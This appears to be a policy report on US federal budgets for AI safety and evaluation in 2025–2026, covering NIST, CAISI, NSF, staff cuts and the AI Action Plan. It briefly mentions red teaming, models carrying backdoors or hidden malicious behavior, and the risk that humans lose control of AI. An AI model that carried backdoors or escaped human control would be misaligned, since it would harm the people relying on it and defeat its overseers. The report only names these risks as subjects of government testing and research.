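# Federal funding for AI safety and evaluation in the United States, 2025–2026

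## How federal money reaches AI testing and safety research

The United States government supports AI safety mainly through testing and research grants. Its own staff test advanced AI models, and its science agencies fund outside researchers who study how such models fail and how to make them more reliable. The main civilian testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Grants for university research come largely from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Congress funds both NIST and NSF through one yearly spending law, the Commerce, Justice, Science appropriations act, or CJS bill. The law provides more than $80 billion a year, of which CAISI has received about $10 million.

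An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. This report focuses mainly on testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for severe risks. These are that a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or that humans could lose control of it. From 2025 on, the Trump administration promised more of this testing while asking Congress for deep cuts at NIST and NSF. Budget figures are one way to judge how seriously the federal government takes these risks, but they are easy to misread because the amounts requested, proposed in committee bills, enacted into law and spent can differ widely.

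### The agencies

NIST's mission is to advance measurement science. It keeps the national standards of measurement and develops test methods for industry, and its AI work is part of that mission. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, describes the three accounts through which Congress funds the agency. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS), the only account that bears directly on AI, pays for the laboratories, including the AI work and CAISI. Industrial Technology Services supports two manufacturing programs outside the agency, and Construction of Research Facilities pays for buildings and repairs.

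STRS also includes earmarks, sums that Congress assigns to named outside projects, so its total can mislead. Between fiscal years 2023 and 2024 the account grew by 13 percent, from $953.0 million to $1,080.0 million. But earmarks more than tripled, while NIST's own laboratory programs shrank by almost 4 percent, from $890.5 million to $857.2 million, according to budget slides from NIST (2024). Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025), from a coalition of outside groups, put the cut to NIST's overall budget in the same year at more than 10 percent. Of these measures, the laboratory figure is the relevant one for AI.

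NSF is an independent agency, founded in 1950, that supports basic research and education in the nonmedical sciences and engineering. In FY2024 it was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information sciences. Its FY2026 appropriation was about $8.8 billion, divided among six accounts. Most of its research grants come from the Research and Related Activities account.

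The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to advise the President, funds almost no research. Its annual budget has been $7.965 million since FY2024, and the House Science Committee counted 24 full-time positions there in FY2025 and an estimated 33 in FY2026. OSTP influences other agencies' budgets through a yearly memo on research priorities for their next budget requests, which it issues with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office. If OSTP declares the testing of frontier models a priority, the money still has to come from another agency's budget, usually that of NIST, NSF, or the Energy or Defense Department.

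### One budget cycle, step by step

The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. Work on each budget starts long before the fiscal year begins. According to a NIST (2026) timeline, the agency prepares its FY2028 request in the same year that Congress debates the FY2027 budget and the executive branch reviews NIST's FY2026 spending plan. NIST sends its draft to the Department of Commerce, Commerce sends a department-wide version to OMB, and at both stages officials fit the request to the administration's priorities.

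The President then sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force. The law requires it by the first Monday in February, but presidents often miss that deadline. The Trump administration sent its FY2026 request on 2 May 2025 and the detailed tables on 30 May. Shortly after the request, each agency submits a budget justification that lays out its plans program by program. These justifications are often the best public source on what an agency wants to do with a small office such as CAISI.

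The Appropriations Committees of the House and the Senate act next. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), a primer from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes their routine. Each committee has twelve subcommittees, one per spending bill. The CJS subcommittee hears agency officials, drafts a bill and votes on it, and the full committee does the same. A written report usually accompanies the bill and explains how the committee wants agencies to use the money. At this point each chamber has its own figures, and neither set is law. The House committee approved its FY2026 CJS bill on 10 September 2025, with a total $12.8 billion above the President's request (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

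The two chambers must then agree on a single text. For FY2026 they did not do so before the fiscal year began, and the government shut down for 43 days. A stopgap law then funded the agencies until 30 January 2026, according to *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026) by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science. The CJS bill became law on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year.

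An appropriation law typically gives each account one lump sum. The House and Senate appropriations committees divide that sum among programs in an explanatory statement, which they negotiate and publish alongside the law. All the money Congress has marked for CAISI comes from lines in these statements. The statements generally do not bind agencies the way a statute does, though agencies mostly follow them anyway. But GAO, Congress's audit office, examined seven provisions of a 2008 spending law and concluded that agencies had to follow the statement's allocations because each provision referred to them. For FY2026, Congress included a more general clause about the statement's effect on "the allocation of funds". The committees also told agencies, in the statement accompanying the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*,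 to follow its directions and to seek approval before moving money away from any program it names.

After the President signs, OMB releases the money in portions, and the agencies send the committees a spending plan, which for FY2026 was due within 45 days. These plans would show how much NIST intends to give CAISI, but agencies seldom publish them, and Congress does not always get what it asked for. The Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* (2025) cites a May 2025 letter in which two senior Democrats, Representative Rosa DeLauro and Senator Patty Murray, complained that several agencies had missed the deadline and that some plans left out hundreds of funding levels. After these steps, the agency obligates the money by hiring staff, signing contracts or awarding grants, and the Treasury makes the payments later.

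An authorization is a separate kind of law from an appropriation. It creates a program or caps its funding but provides no money, and Congress may leave an authorized program unfunded. A bill authorizing $50 million for AI testing would therefore add nothing to any budget until an appropriation followed. Saturno and Lynch note that Congress can also fund an activity that no act has authorized, and that the appropriation then in effect serves as its own authorization.

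### Floors and ceilings

When an explanatory statement gives "no less than" a certain sum for a purpose, the agency should spend at least that much on it. "Up to" sets only a maximum, so an agency can spend far less, or nothing, and stay within the wording. The FY2024 statement, in the Congressional Record (2024), uses both in one sentence about NASA's plan to bring rock samples back from Mars. NASA was to spend no less than $300 million on the program and up to the amount in the President's request.

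The verb "encourage" is weaker still. The same statement encourages NIST to increase support for artificial intelligence, quantum science, biotechnology and advanced communications "within the funds provided", but names no sum for any of them. "Within the funds provided" means that the money must come out of the account's existing total, so more for one program leaves less for the others.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* explains that an agency violates the Antideficiency Act if it exceeds a spending cap written into statute. A cap in an explanatory statement is less binding. The FY2026 statement allots CAISI up to $10 million, within a minimum of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, but NIST's June 2026 slides put the center's base budget at $11.0 million. Directives like this one are a guide to what an agency spends, but its accounts are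 needed to confirm the amount.

### What a stopgap does to promised growth

When the fiscal year begins without a regular appropriation, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at the previous year's funding rate. A short one releases money in proportion to the weeks it covers and normally bars agencies from starting new activities. Even when both the President and Congress want to expand a program, the agency cannot use the planned increase to hire staff until it becomes law. If the increase passes, the agency has less of the year left to use it.

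A full-year continuing resolution usually drops the bar on new activities, since Congress has no later funding decision to protect. But it makes the old funding level final unless Congress adds an exception for a particular account (an "anomaly"). The law of 15 March 2025 was a full-year continuing resolution covering all twelve spending bills. It held FY2025 to the levels and conditions of FY2024, dropped the earmarks, and came without a new explanatory statement.

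NIST's accounts show the effect, in millions of dollars:

| Account | FY2024 enacted | FY2025 enacted |
|---|---:|---:|
| STRS, laboratory programs | 857.2 | 857.2 |
| STRS, earmarks | 222.8 | 0 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction, NIST's own facilities | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Construction, earmarks | 80.2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,460.0** | **1,157.0** |

Total funding fell by a fifth, but funding for NIST's own work did not change. Congress enacted none of the increase that the Biden administration requested for FY2025, which would have raised the laboratory programs to $975.0 million. The request included $47.7 million of new money for AI research, standards and testing, including the AI Safety Institute.

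### The AI Safety Institute and its first money

The Department of Commerce announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. The executive branch created the institute without a law specifically establishing it, and it had no appropriation for its first months.

The first came in March 2024, in the explanatory statement for FY2024. Congress provided "no less than" the FY2023 level for NIST's existing AI research and its new duties under the executive order. Within those funds, up to $10 million was "available for the establishment of a U.S. AI Safety Institute". This guaranteed little, because the minimum for all of NIST's AI work stayed at the FY2023 level despite the added duties, and the institute had a maximum but no minimum. The money also had to come from laboratory programs that Congress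 was cutting in the same law.

The institute's supporters described the sum more favorably. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called it a strong down payment in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, though the announcement kept the words "up to". Four senators from both parties welcomed "$10 million in initial funding" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. They said NIST would use the money to hire experts in capability evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), help set up a joint research center, and support a consortium of companies and other organizations.

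Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, told a House hearing in May 2024 that the FY2024 cuts had led to a hiring freeze and the departure of students and postdoctoral researchers, and that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without additional funding. Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024) reported these remarks and said that House Republicans aimed to cut NIST's funding by a further 6 percent for FY2025.

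In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund awarded the Department of Commerce $10 million for the institute's growth, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Congress created the fund in 2017 to pay for technology projects at civilian agencies and, according to MeriTalk, added a one-time $1 billion in 2021. The award equaled the institute's funding ceiling for a full year. But it was a single grant from outside NIST's appropriation, and the yearly figure officials usually quote does not include it.

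The full-year continuing resolution for FY2025 had no explanatory statement, and so no new line for the institute, but it carried over the $10 million ceiling with the other FY2024 terms. Public Knowledge's coalition letter of May 2025 accurately stated that NIST "may use up to $10 million annually" for the institute. By January 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*, a release from Senator Maria Cantwell, had omitted the "up to" and described $10 million for the center as equivalent to "the FY24/FY25 enacted levels". That is a fair summary of what Congress permitted, but it does not establish that NIST spent $10 million on the institute in either year, and it leaves out the grant from the modernization fund. The release also gives NIST's total for both years as $1.46 billion, which is correct only for FY2024.

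### Why there is no total for AI safety

Unlike the institute, AI safety as a whole has no budget line with a stated amount. The federal government has no central research budget either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025), each agency builds its own, and the national figure is the sum of what the agencies report. OMB classifies that spending by type of work, such as basic research, applied research or equipment, with no separate category for research on the risks of AI. The total also depends on OMB's definitions, which since FY2017 have left out some of the Defense Department's development work.

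Totals for AI safety in the FY2025 budget request vary widely depending on what is counted. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), from an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules for AI, highlighted $50 million for the AI Safety Institute and $37 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, for a total of $87 million. The Office of Management and Budget listed $65 million for Commerce to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI", without separating the three aims. The Energy Department requested $455 million for both AI in science and AI's "safety, security, and resilience", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Biden Budget Proposal Advances AI Priorities*. The Commerce and Energy requests total $520 million, about six times the advocacy group's figure, but much of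 that would pay for using AI in science. All of these figures were requests, and FY2025 ended in a continuing resolution.

Better bookkeeping would not settle how much federal money goes to AI safety, because much of the work has more than one purpose. A NIST project that measures how reliably a model follows instructions is useful both to a company choosing a product and to someone worried about loss of control. An NSF grant on why neural networks fail on unfamiliar inputs may not contain the word "safety". Export controls are even harder to classify. The FY2026 explanatory statement gives the Commerce bureau that enforces them at least $10 million more than in FY2024 to police sales of advanced chips, an increase at least as large as CAISI's entire funding ceiling. Whether that money counts as safety spending depends on whether one sees China's access to computing power as a frontier risk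 or thinks of safety only as the testing of models.

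## Staff cuts, a new name and the first budget request, January to July 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 soon after returning to office in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute remained, but no law protected it, and it was losing its leaders. Laurie Locascio had left NIST at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private standards organization. Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, left in early February. Under Kelly, the institute had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release and had worked with similar bodies abroad, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). In a farewell post quoted in Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025), Kelly wrote that no other group in the federal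 government could match the institute's technical skill or subject expertise.

### Planned layoffs and actual departures

On 19 February, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss its probationary employees. Federal workers are usually on probation for their first year, when the government can fire them more easily. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST could dismiss up to about 500 people, roughly 15 percent of its staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the cuts would leave the AI Safety Institute "gutted". That was plausible because the institute was little more than a year old, so most of its employees were still on probation. But some of Bloomberg's sources said that officials had not yet decided how many people to fire.

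On 3 March the Department of Commerce dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about a seventh of the number expected. Of these, 42 had joined the agency under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). Axios (2025) reported that none of the 73 were technical staff. Neither outlet reported how many worked on AI safety. If Axios was right, the scientists and engineers who tested models kept their jobs, and any losses at the institute were among the 31 who worked outside the CHIPS offices.

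The legal basis for these dismissals was doubtful. A federal court in California had just ruled that the government's central personnel office had no authority to order agencies to fire people, though the ruling concerned departments other than Commerce. A court later found the mass firings of probationary workers illegal, but did not require agencies to rehire many of them.

Far more people left NIST in other ways. In June 2025, NIST told its advisory committee that it had about 420 fewer employees as of May. It attributed the drop to the loss of probationary staff and to three voluntary programs: early retirement, buyouts, and deferred resignation, which let employees quit but stay on the payroll for several more months. Using government personnel data, Zhang (2026) found in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* that more than 700 people left NIST during 2025 and that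 the agency shrank by 17 percent. The data list only about 80 of these departures as deferred resignations, but the records may be incomplete.

The administration told agencies to plan large "reductions in force", the official term for abolishing jobs and dismissing the people in them. Many NIST employees feared these layoffs, but Zhang found none completed there in 2025. But the agency could replace few of the people it did lose, because the administration had frozen federal hiring in January.

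None of these totals shows how many of the departing employees worked on AI safety. The best available evidence concerns the Information Technology Laboratory, which runs NIST's AI programs outside the institute. In early 2026 its director, Kevin Stine, said that it had lost about 89 employees in a year and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). That is a loss of nearly a quarter. The senior staff who left included David Ferraiolo, who led a group in the laboratory's Computer Security Division and departed along with roughly ten colleagues, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official who worked on AI policy, expected NIST to produce less research that companies could use.

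NIST also had vacancies in its senior leadership. Craig Burkhardt, a lawyer, was acting director by June. Burkhardt (2025) presented seven leadership changes to the advisory committee in *NIST Announcements*. Six of the new officials, including the chief financial officer, were acting.

The published figures therefore do not support the February prediction that the institute would lose most of its staff. They do not show that it kept its staff either, because NIST's losses came mainly from resignations and retirements, which neither NIST nor Zhang broke down by program.

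### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The change followed a wider turn away from the word "safety". At an international AI summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance had called for less AI regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Days later Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would stop working on bias and disinformation.

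Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists at a confirmation hearing in January and favored a "light-touch model" for AI, in which the government helps write standards that companies adopt by choice. The reasons he gave in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* were more combative. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint fits the institute poorly, because it had no power to regulate, companies chose whether to give it their models, and Lutnick cited no case of it censoring anyone.

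Most of the institute's technical work carried over. CAISI stayed inside NIST and was to keep making voluntary agreements with AI developers, testing their models for national security risks, and writing guidelines with other parts of NIST. It was also to develop tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. In his statement, Lutnick put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations of national security risks and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

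That list covers most of frontier risk but omits the loss of human control. The words "such as" leave room for it, but "demonstrable" favors dangers that tests can already show. In mid-2025, loss of control was mostly a danger that researchers expected from later models. The statement mentions hidden malicious behavior only as a possible threat from adversaries' AI systems. It does not mention bias or other social harms, which were among the concerns that led to the creation of the American and British institutes.

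Several tasks were new or had a new purpose:

- comparing American AI systems with those of adversaries, and tracking the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- looking for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence in adversaries' AI
- opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments"
- serving as the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government

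The third of these changed the institute's foreign role most. Under Kelly, it had worked with other countries' safety institutes on a shared technical problem. CAISI now also had to defend American companies against those countries' rules. Several of the added tasks call for market analysts or diplomats rather than people who can test a model. Lutnick's statement did not specify a budget or staffing level for them.

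### What the White House proposed to cut

When Lutnick announced the new name, the White House had already asked Congress to shrink NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. The FY2026 request would have cut NIST's budget by $325 million, or 28 percent, from the level enacted for FY2025. The table compares the request with the enacted level, in millions of dollars.

| Account or program | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request | Change |
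|---|---:|---:|---:|
| STRS (research, including AI) | 857.2 | 707.2 | −150.0 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 0 | −175.0 |
| Manufacturing USA | 37.0 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Construction of Research Facilities | 87.8 | 87.8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,157.0** | **832.0** | **−325.0** |

More than half of the proposed cut was unrelated to AI. It would have ended federal funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which pays for 51 centers that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. Only the $150 million cut to the research account was relevant to AI testing.

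Other sources give different figures for the same request. NIST's budget justification, the *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, puts the cut at about $628 million because it compares the request with FY2024, when the total still included $303 million in earmarks. Lewis-Burke Associates (2025), a firm that lobbies for universities and research institutes, put the request at $912 million (misprinted as billions) before NIST had published its justification. The extra $80 million matches the construction earmarks that the request removed, so the firm probably counted them by mistake.

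The justification divides the research account into three parts. The largest, which pays for NIST's six laboratories, would have fallen from $743.5 million to $618.0 million, a cut of 17 percent. Standards coordination and special programs would have lost $20.7 million, and central computing and administrative systems $3.8 million. The account would have lost 579 of its 2,793 positions, with 556 of those losses in the laboratories.

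Actual laboratory spending would have fallen more steeply, by 28 percent from its FY2024 level. In FY2024 the laboratories committed $858.1 million to salaries, contracts and other costs, well above that year's appropriation, because NIST still had money from earlier years. The request assumed no such reserve for FY2026.

NIST named the fields it planned to reduce or eliminate but gave no separate dollar figure for most of them. The materials and manufacturing fields included environmental measurement, computational chemistry, nanomaterials and magnetic materials. Elsewhere in the laboratories, NIST listed atomic spectroscopy, firearm forensics, biophysics, health science and the testing of health information technology. It would also have scaled back its neutron research center, which more than 3,000 researchers use in a typical year. Outside the laboratories, it would have closed its greenhouse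 gas measurement program and the Baldrige program, which gives a national award to well-run organizations.

Some of the positions were probably empty by the time Congress saw the request. NIST had already lost hundreds of employees, and it described part of the reduction as the "strategic elimination of vacant positions". For cybersecurity and privacy, health and biological measurement, and the resilience of buildings and infrastructure, the only reason given in the justification for lower spending is that NIST had fewer staff after the "workforce changes in 2025". The request would thus have removed the money NIST needed to replace the people who had left.

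### What the request offered AI

The White House presented AI as an exception to the cuts. In a May fact sheet, it promised a budget that "maintains funding for research in artificial intelligence and quantum information science" at key agencies, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies*. Lewis-Burke Associates also concluded that the administration had generally spared the two fields from major cuts, and found some targeted increases. The administration planned to protect them even at NSF, which would have lost more than half of its total budget.

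The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the FY2026 request for AI research at $2.8 billion across all participating agencies, but this total gives little indication of how much was for safety. The money was to support work ranging from basic methods and datasets to partnerships with industry. One of six focus areas covers both research on making AI systems easier to interpret and control and defenses against cyberattacks. The council published the supplement in May 2026, months after the FY2026 budget had become law and too late to help Congress judge the request.

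The promise to maintain AI funding is hard to verify for NIST because NIST's budget justification gives no sum for AI, past or proposed. The justification repeatedly names AI as a priority and describes NIST's tests and standards as a way to "enable U.S. dominance in AI technologies", but its table of program increases has a single entry, "No increases requested."

The justification also never mentions CAISI or the AI Safety Institute, and neither appears on its charts of NIST's current and proposed organization. Lutnick had just given the center a broad mandate, so the omission does not mean that the administration wanted to close it. The new name may have come too late for the document, but that would not explain why the old one is missing. The center's size does not explain the omission either, since the same justification sets aside $5 million for air filters and ventilation in one clean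 room, half of the institute's annual ceiling of $10 million.

In June 2025 NIST told its advisory committee that it planned to invest $10.0 million of its existing research money in AI during FY2025, the year already under way, and another $8.0 million in quantum technology. Together these came to about 2 percent of the research account. The $10.0 million was NIST's clearest figure for AI at the time, and was to pay for research, testing methods, technical guidance and what NIST called AI "gold standards".

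This $10.0 million equals the institute's ceiling, but it may have been meant for a proposed AI Accelerator. *NIST's Alignment with Administration Priorities* (Szakal and Sunder, 2025) used the same phrase, "gold standards", for the accelerator, which would have built facilities and tools for testing AI at NIST and worked with companies to put the results into practice, with visible effects on adoption within three to four years. According to NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology Minutes* (2025), Stine explained how the accelerator would work alongside CAISI and industrial partners. The minutes record no division of the money between the accelerator and CAISI. If the whole sum was for the accelerator, it was not a budget for testing frontier models.

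The justification also records a transfer of $5.7 million in FY2024 for "IT modernization" from the General Services Administration, which houses the Technology Modernization Fund. The transfer could be the first part of the fund's $10 million award for the AI Safety Institute, but the document does not name the project. NIST had not committed any of the $5.7 million by the end of that fiscal year. If the money was part of the award, the institute entered 2025 with much of its extra money unspent.

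Axios pointed out that flat funding is technically a cut, because prices rise. If NIST held AI funding at about $10 million, though, 3 percent inflation would reduce its value by only about $300,000 a year. The condition of the rest of NIST mattered more, because a small testing center depends on experts it does not employ. To find out whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, testers need chemists to write the questions and judge the answers. They also need experts in biology and computer security for tests in those fields. In his statement, Lutnick told CAISI to work with the rest of NIST.

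Some of the proposed cuts fell in these areas. The list of programs to reduce or eliminate included computational chemistry, biophysics and health science, and spending on cybersecurity and privacy was to fall. NIST did not report whether people in those programs had helped to test AI models, so the damage to CAISI's work is impossible to estimate. Other items on the list, such as firearm forensics and magnetic materials, have no obvious connection to that work. The White House could fairly say that it had not singled out AI for cuts. Its claim to have protected AI is weaker, because the White House counted only money labeled as AI research, not the people and laboratories that research relied on.

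### The argument over the cuts

The administration publicly justified cutting NIST's budget mainly on climate grounds. In its May budget outline, it accused the agency of funding awards "for the development of curricula that advance a radical climate agenda", as MeriTalk reported, and gave that as the reason for the full $325 million cut. NIST's own budget justification does not support that explanation. The greenhouse gas program belonged to a part of the budget that would have lost $20.7 million, and environmental measurement was one of many fields in the laboratories. Ending the manufacturing partnership accounted for $175 million of the cut.

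The justification makes a better case program by program. It argues that the manufacturing centers should support themselves, as Congress originally intended, and that the partnership "struggles to deliver meaningful and scaled solutions". In September 2024, the Commerce Department's inspector general had given some reason to doubt the program's results, reporting that NIST overstated the partnership's economic impact to Congress.

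NIST argued that dropping less important laboratory work would let it "invest in efforts that align with mission priorities", including AI. A research agency has to choose, and firearm forensics may well matter less than AI testing. Szakal and Sunder cited the request's priority on emerging technologies as evidence that NIST was following the President's agenda. Stine similarly said in 2026 that the staff losses had forced "a very focused discussion on prioritization" and that emerging technologies would get adequate resources.

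But the request did not move the savings to AI. It cut $150 million from the research account and added nothing to any program in it. Adding a tenth of that sum to the institute's annual ceiling would have more than doubled it. Although the administration sought no new money to test AI for dangers, it requested an extra $122 million for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, partly to protect American technology from China.

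Critics had made their main arguments in February, when they expected NIST to fire all of its probationary staff. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, told Meyer that "the savings would be trivial" but that the harm to national security would be immense. He was right about the savings, since the institute's $10 million ceiling was about 3 percent of the cut that the White House later sought at NIST. The harm to security would depend on how much the institute's tests reduced the risk of an attack, which nobody had measured. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive.

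Other critics argued that the layoffs would undermine the administration's own goals. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the planned layoffs "a gift to China". Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, argued that the layoffs would weaken the government's expertise in AI and probably delay Trump's goals for the technology. Broadband Breakfast's *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (2025) reported that the telecommunications trade association TIA had also raised concerns after the March firings. The institute kept more of its staff in March than these critics had feared, but their argument about lost expertise applied equally to the resignations that followed and to the positions the budget request would have abolished.

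Members of both parties in Congress objected to the size of the research cuts, according to Lewis-Burke Associates. In July, a House subcommittee rejected the cuts proposed for NIST.

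## What the AI Action Plan promised on frontier risk, and what money came with it

On 23 July 2025, less than two months after sending Congress its detailed proposal to cut NIST, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Most of the plan is about growth through fewer regulations, more data centers and more exports of American AI. But it also covers frontier risk, and more fully than Lutnick's statement had the month before. The White House warned that the strongest models could soon create new dangers to national security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Because American models were the most capable, it expected their dangers to show early what adversaries' models would be able to do.

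### The tasks in the plan

The plan presents its proposals as "recommended policy actions" and usually names one or more agencies for each. The table below lists the actions most directly related to frontier risk, using the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies. Interpretability means working out why a model produces a particular output. Robustness means resistance to inputs designed to make the model fail. DARPA is the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research.

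| Task | Agencies | Sum or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models for cyber risks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | CAISI, with agencies expert in those fields and with the developers | Neither |
| Assess adversaries' AI for weaknesses, backdoors and foreign influence, and compare it with American AI | CAISI, with national security agencies | Neither |
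| Study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | CAISI | Neither |
| Build and update national security evaluations | CAISI, national security agencies, research institutions | Neither |
| Recruit leading AI researchers into government | NIST and CAISI, Energy, Defense, intelligence agencies | Neither |
| Start a program on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF | Neither |
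| Give the same subjects priority in the next national AI research plan | OSTP, which leads that plan | Neither |
| Hold a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF | Neither |
| Develop the science of measuring and evaluating AI | NIST, Energy, NSF | Neither |
| Write guidelines so that agencies can test their own AI systems | NIST, including CAISI | Neither |
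| Hold meetings on how to build evaluations | CAISI | No sum; at least twice a year |
| Build testbeds for trying out AI in secure, realistic settings | Energy, NSF | Neither |
| Make federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers | None | Neither |
| Help DNA suppliers share data on suspicious customers | OSTP | Neither |

The only timing in the table is for the meetings, which are probably the cheapest item on it.

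Lutnick had already given CAISI several of these tasks in June, including the tests for weapons risks and the comparison with adversaries' systems. The plan added work on interpretability and control, the science of evaluation, and recruitment. Seventeen of its recommendations name CAISI, counting one that appears twice, and many give the center a part in work other than testing, such as security standards for data centers, the response to AI failures, intelligence on foreign AI projects, and a standard for the intelligence agencies' own AI. An office with a ceiling of $10 million a year could hardly do all of this in depth, and the plan does not rank the tasks. To recruit, CAISI also needed exemptions from the federal hiring freeze and money for salaries.

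Loss of human control is again missing from the list of national security risks. The closest the plan comes is the DARPA program, whose subjects include "AI control systems". The White House justified that program mainly on practical grounds, saying that frontier models are hard to trust in defense work "where lives are at stake" because nobody can fully explain what they do. Research done for that reason may still help against loss of control, since a method that reveals a model's reasoning to the military would also reveal it to safety researchers. But a program manager who answers to the Defense Department would have reason to put the reliability of military systems ahead of dangers from later models.

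The plan's heading on AI interpretability, control and robustness begins with the word "invest", but the section beneath it contains a research program with no budget, a line in a future strategy and a hackathon. Some readers still took the plan as a promise of money. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that had criticized the planned layoffs at NIST, saw at the plan's heart "a call for major investment in AI interpretability, control, and robustness". Bullock (2025) was more careful in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcoming the section on testing frontier models but writing that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what the agencies did.

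### The yearly research memos

The research memos from OSTP and OMB affect agencies' budget requests more directly than the plan does. In the FY2027 memo, issued in September 2025, the White House (2025) listed AI first among six technologies under the first of five priorities. In basic AI research, it emphasized, among other things, "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and their robustness and security. It also wanted better methods for evaluating AI.

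This follows the plan's research agenda closely, except on testing. The memo's examples of what to measure are reliability, accuracy and robustness, which matter to any buyer of an AI system. Its passage on AI does not mention testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The memo sets no funding amount for any priority, and its other priorities range from missile defense to seabed mapping, so an agency could follow it faithfully and spend nothing on AI safety.

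On 21 July 2026, OSTP director Michael Kratsios and OMB director Russell Vought issued the memo for FY2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026). It doesn't mention interpretability, the robustness of AI models or methods for evaluating them, all of which were in the previous year's memo. Its opening paragraph lists "frontier artificial intelligence" among the technologies that depend on basic research, but the rest of its discussion of AI is mostly about using AI in other sciences. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to fund models trained on scientific data, the datasets themselves and automated laboratories. Their priorities in mathematics and computer science include cryptography, optimization and computational complexity.

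One possible reason is that Kratsios and Vought did not want the government's main AI program to end up "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant", as they wrote in the memo. This concern is partly justified, since the leading AI companies pay for interpretability research and test their own models. It applies less to work that a company gains little from, such as tests that outsiders can run on every company's models. Kratsios and Vought also told agencies to favor research "that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own". An NSF official who wanted to fund safety research could cite that line, but would not have had to argue the case under the 2025 memo.

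The change came too late to affect the FY2026 and FY2027 budget requests, which the White House had already sent to Congress. Any effect will appear in the FY2028 request, due in early 2027.

### New money for other AI work

Congress put new money into AI nineteen days before the plan appeared, through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of 4 July 2025. The act appropriated funds directly, outside the yearly spending bills, and two of its provisions gave the Energy Department money specifically for AI.

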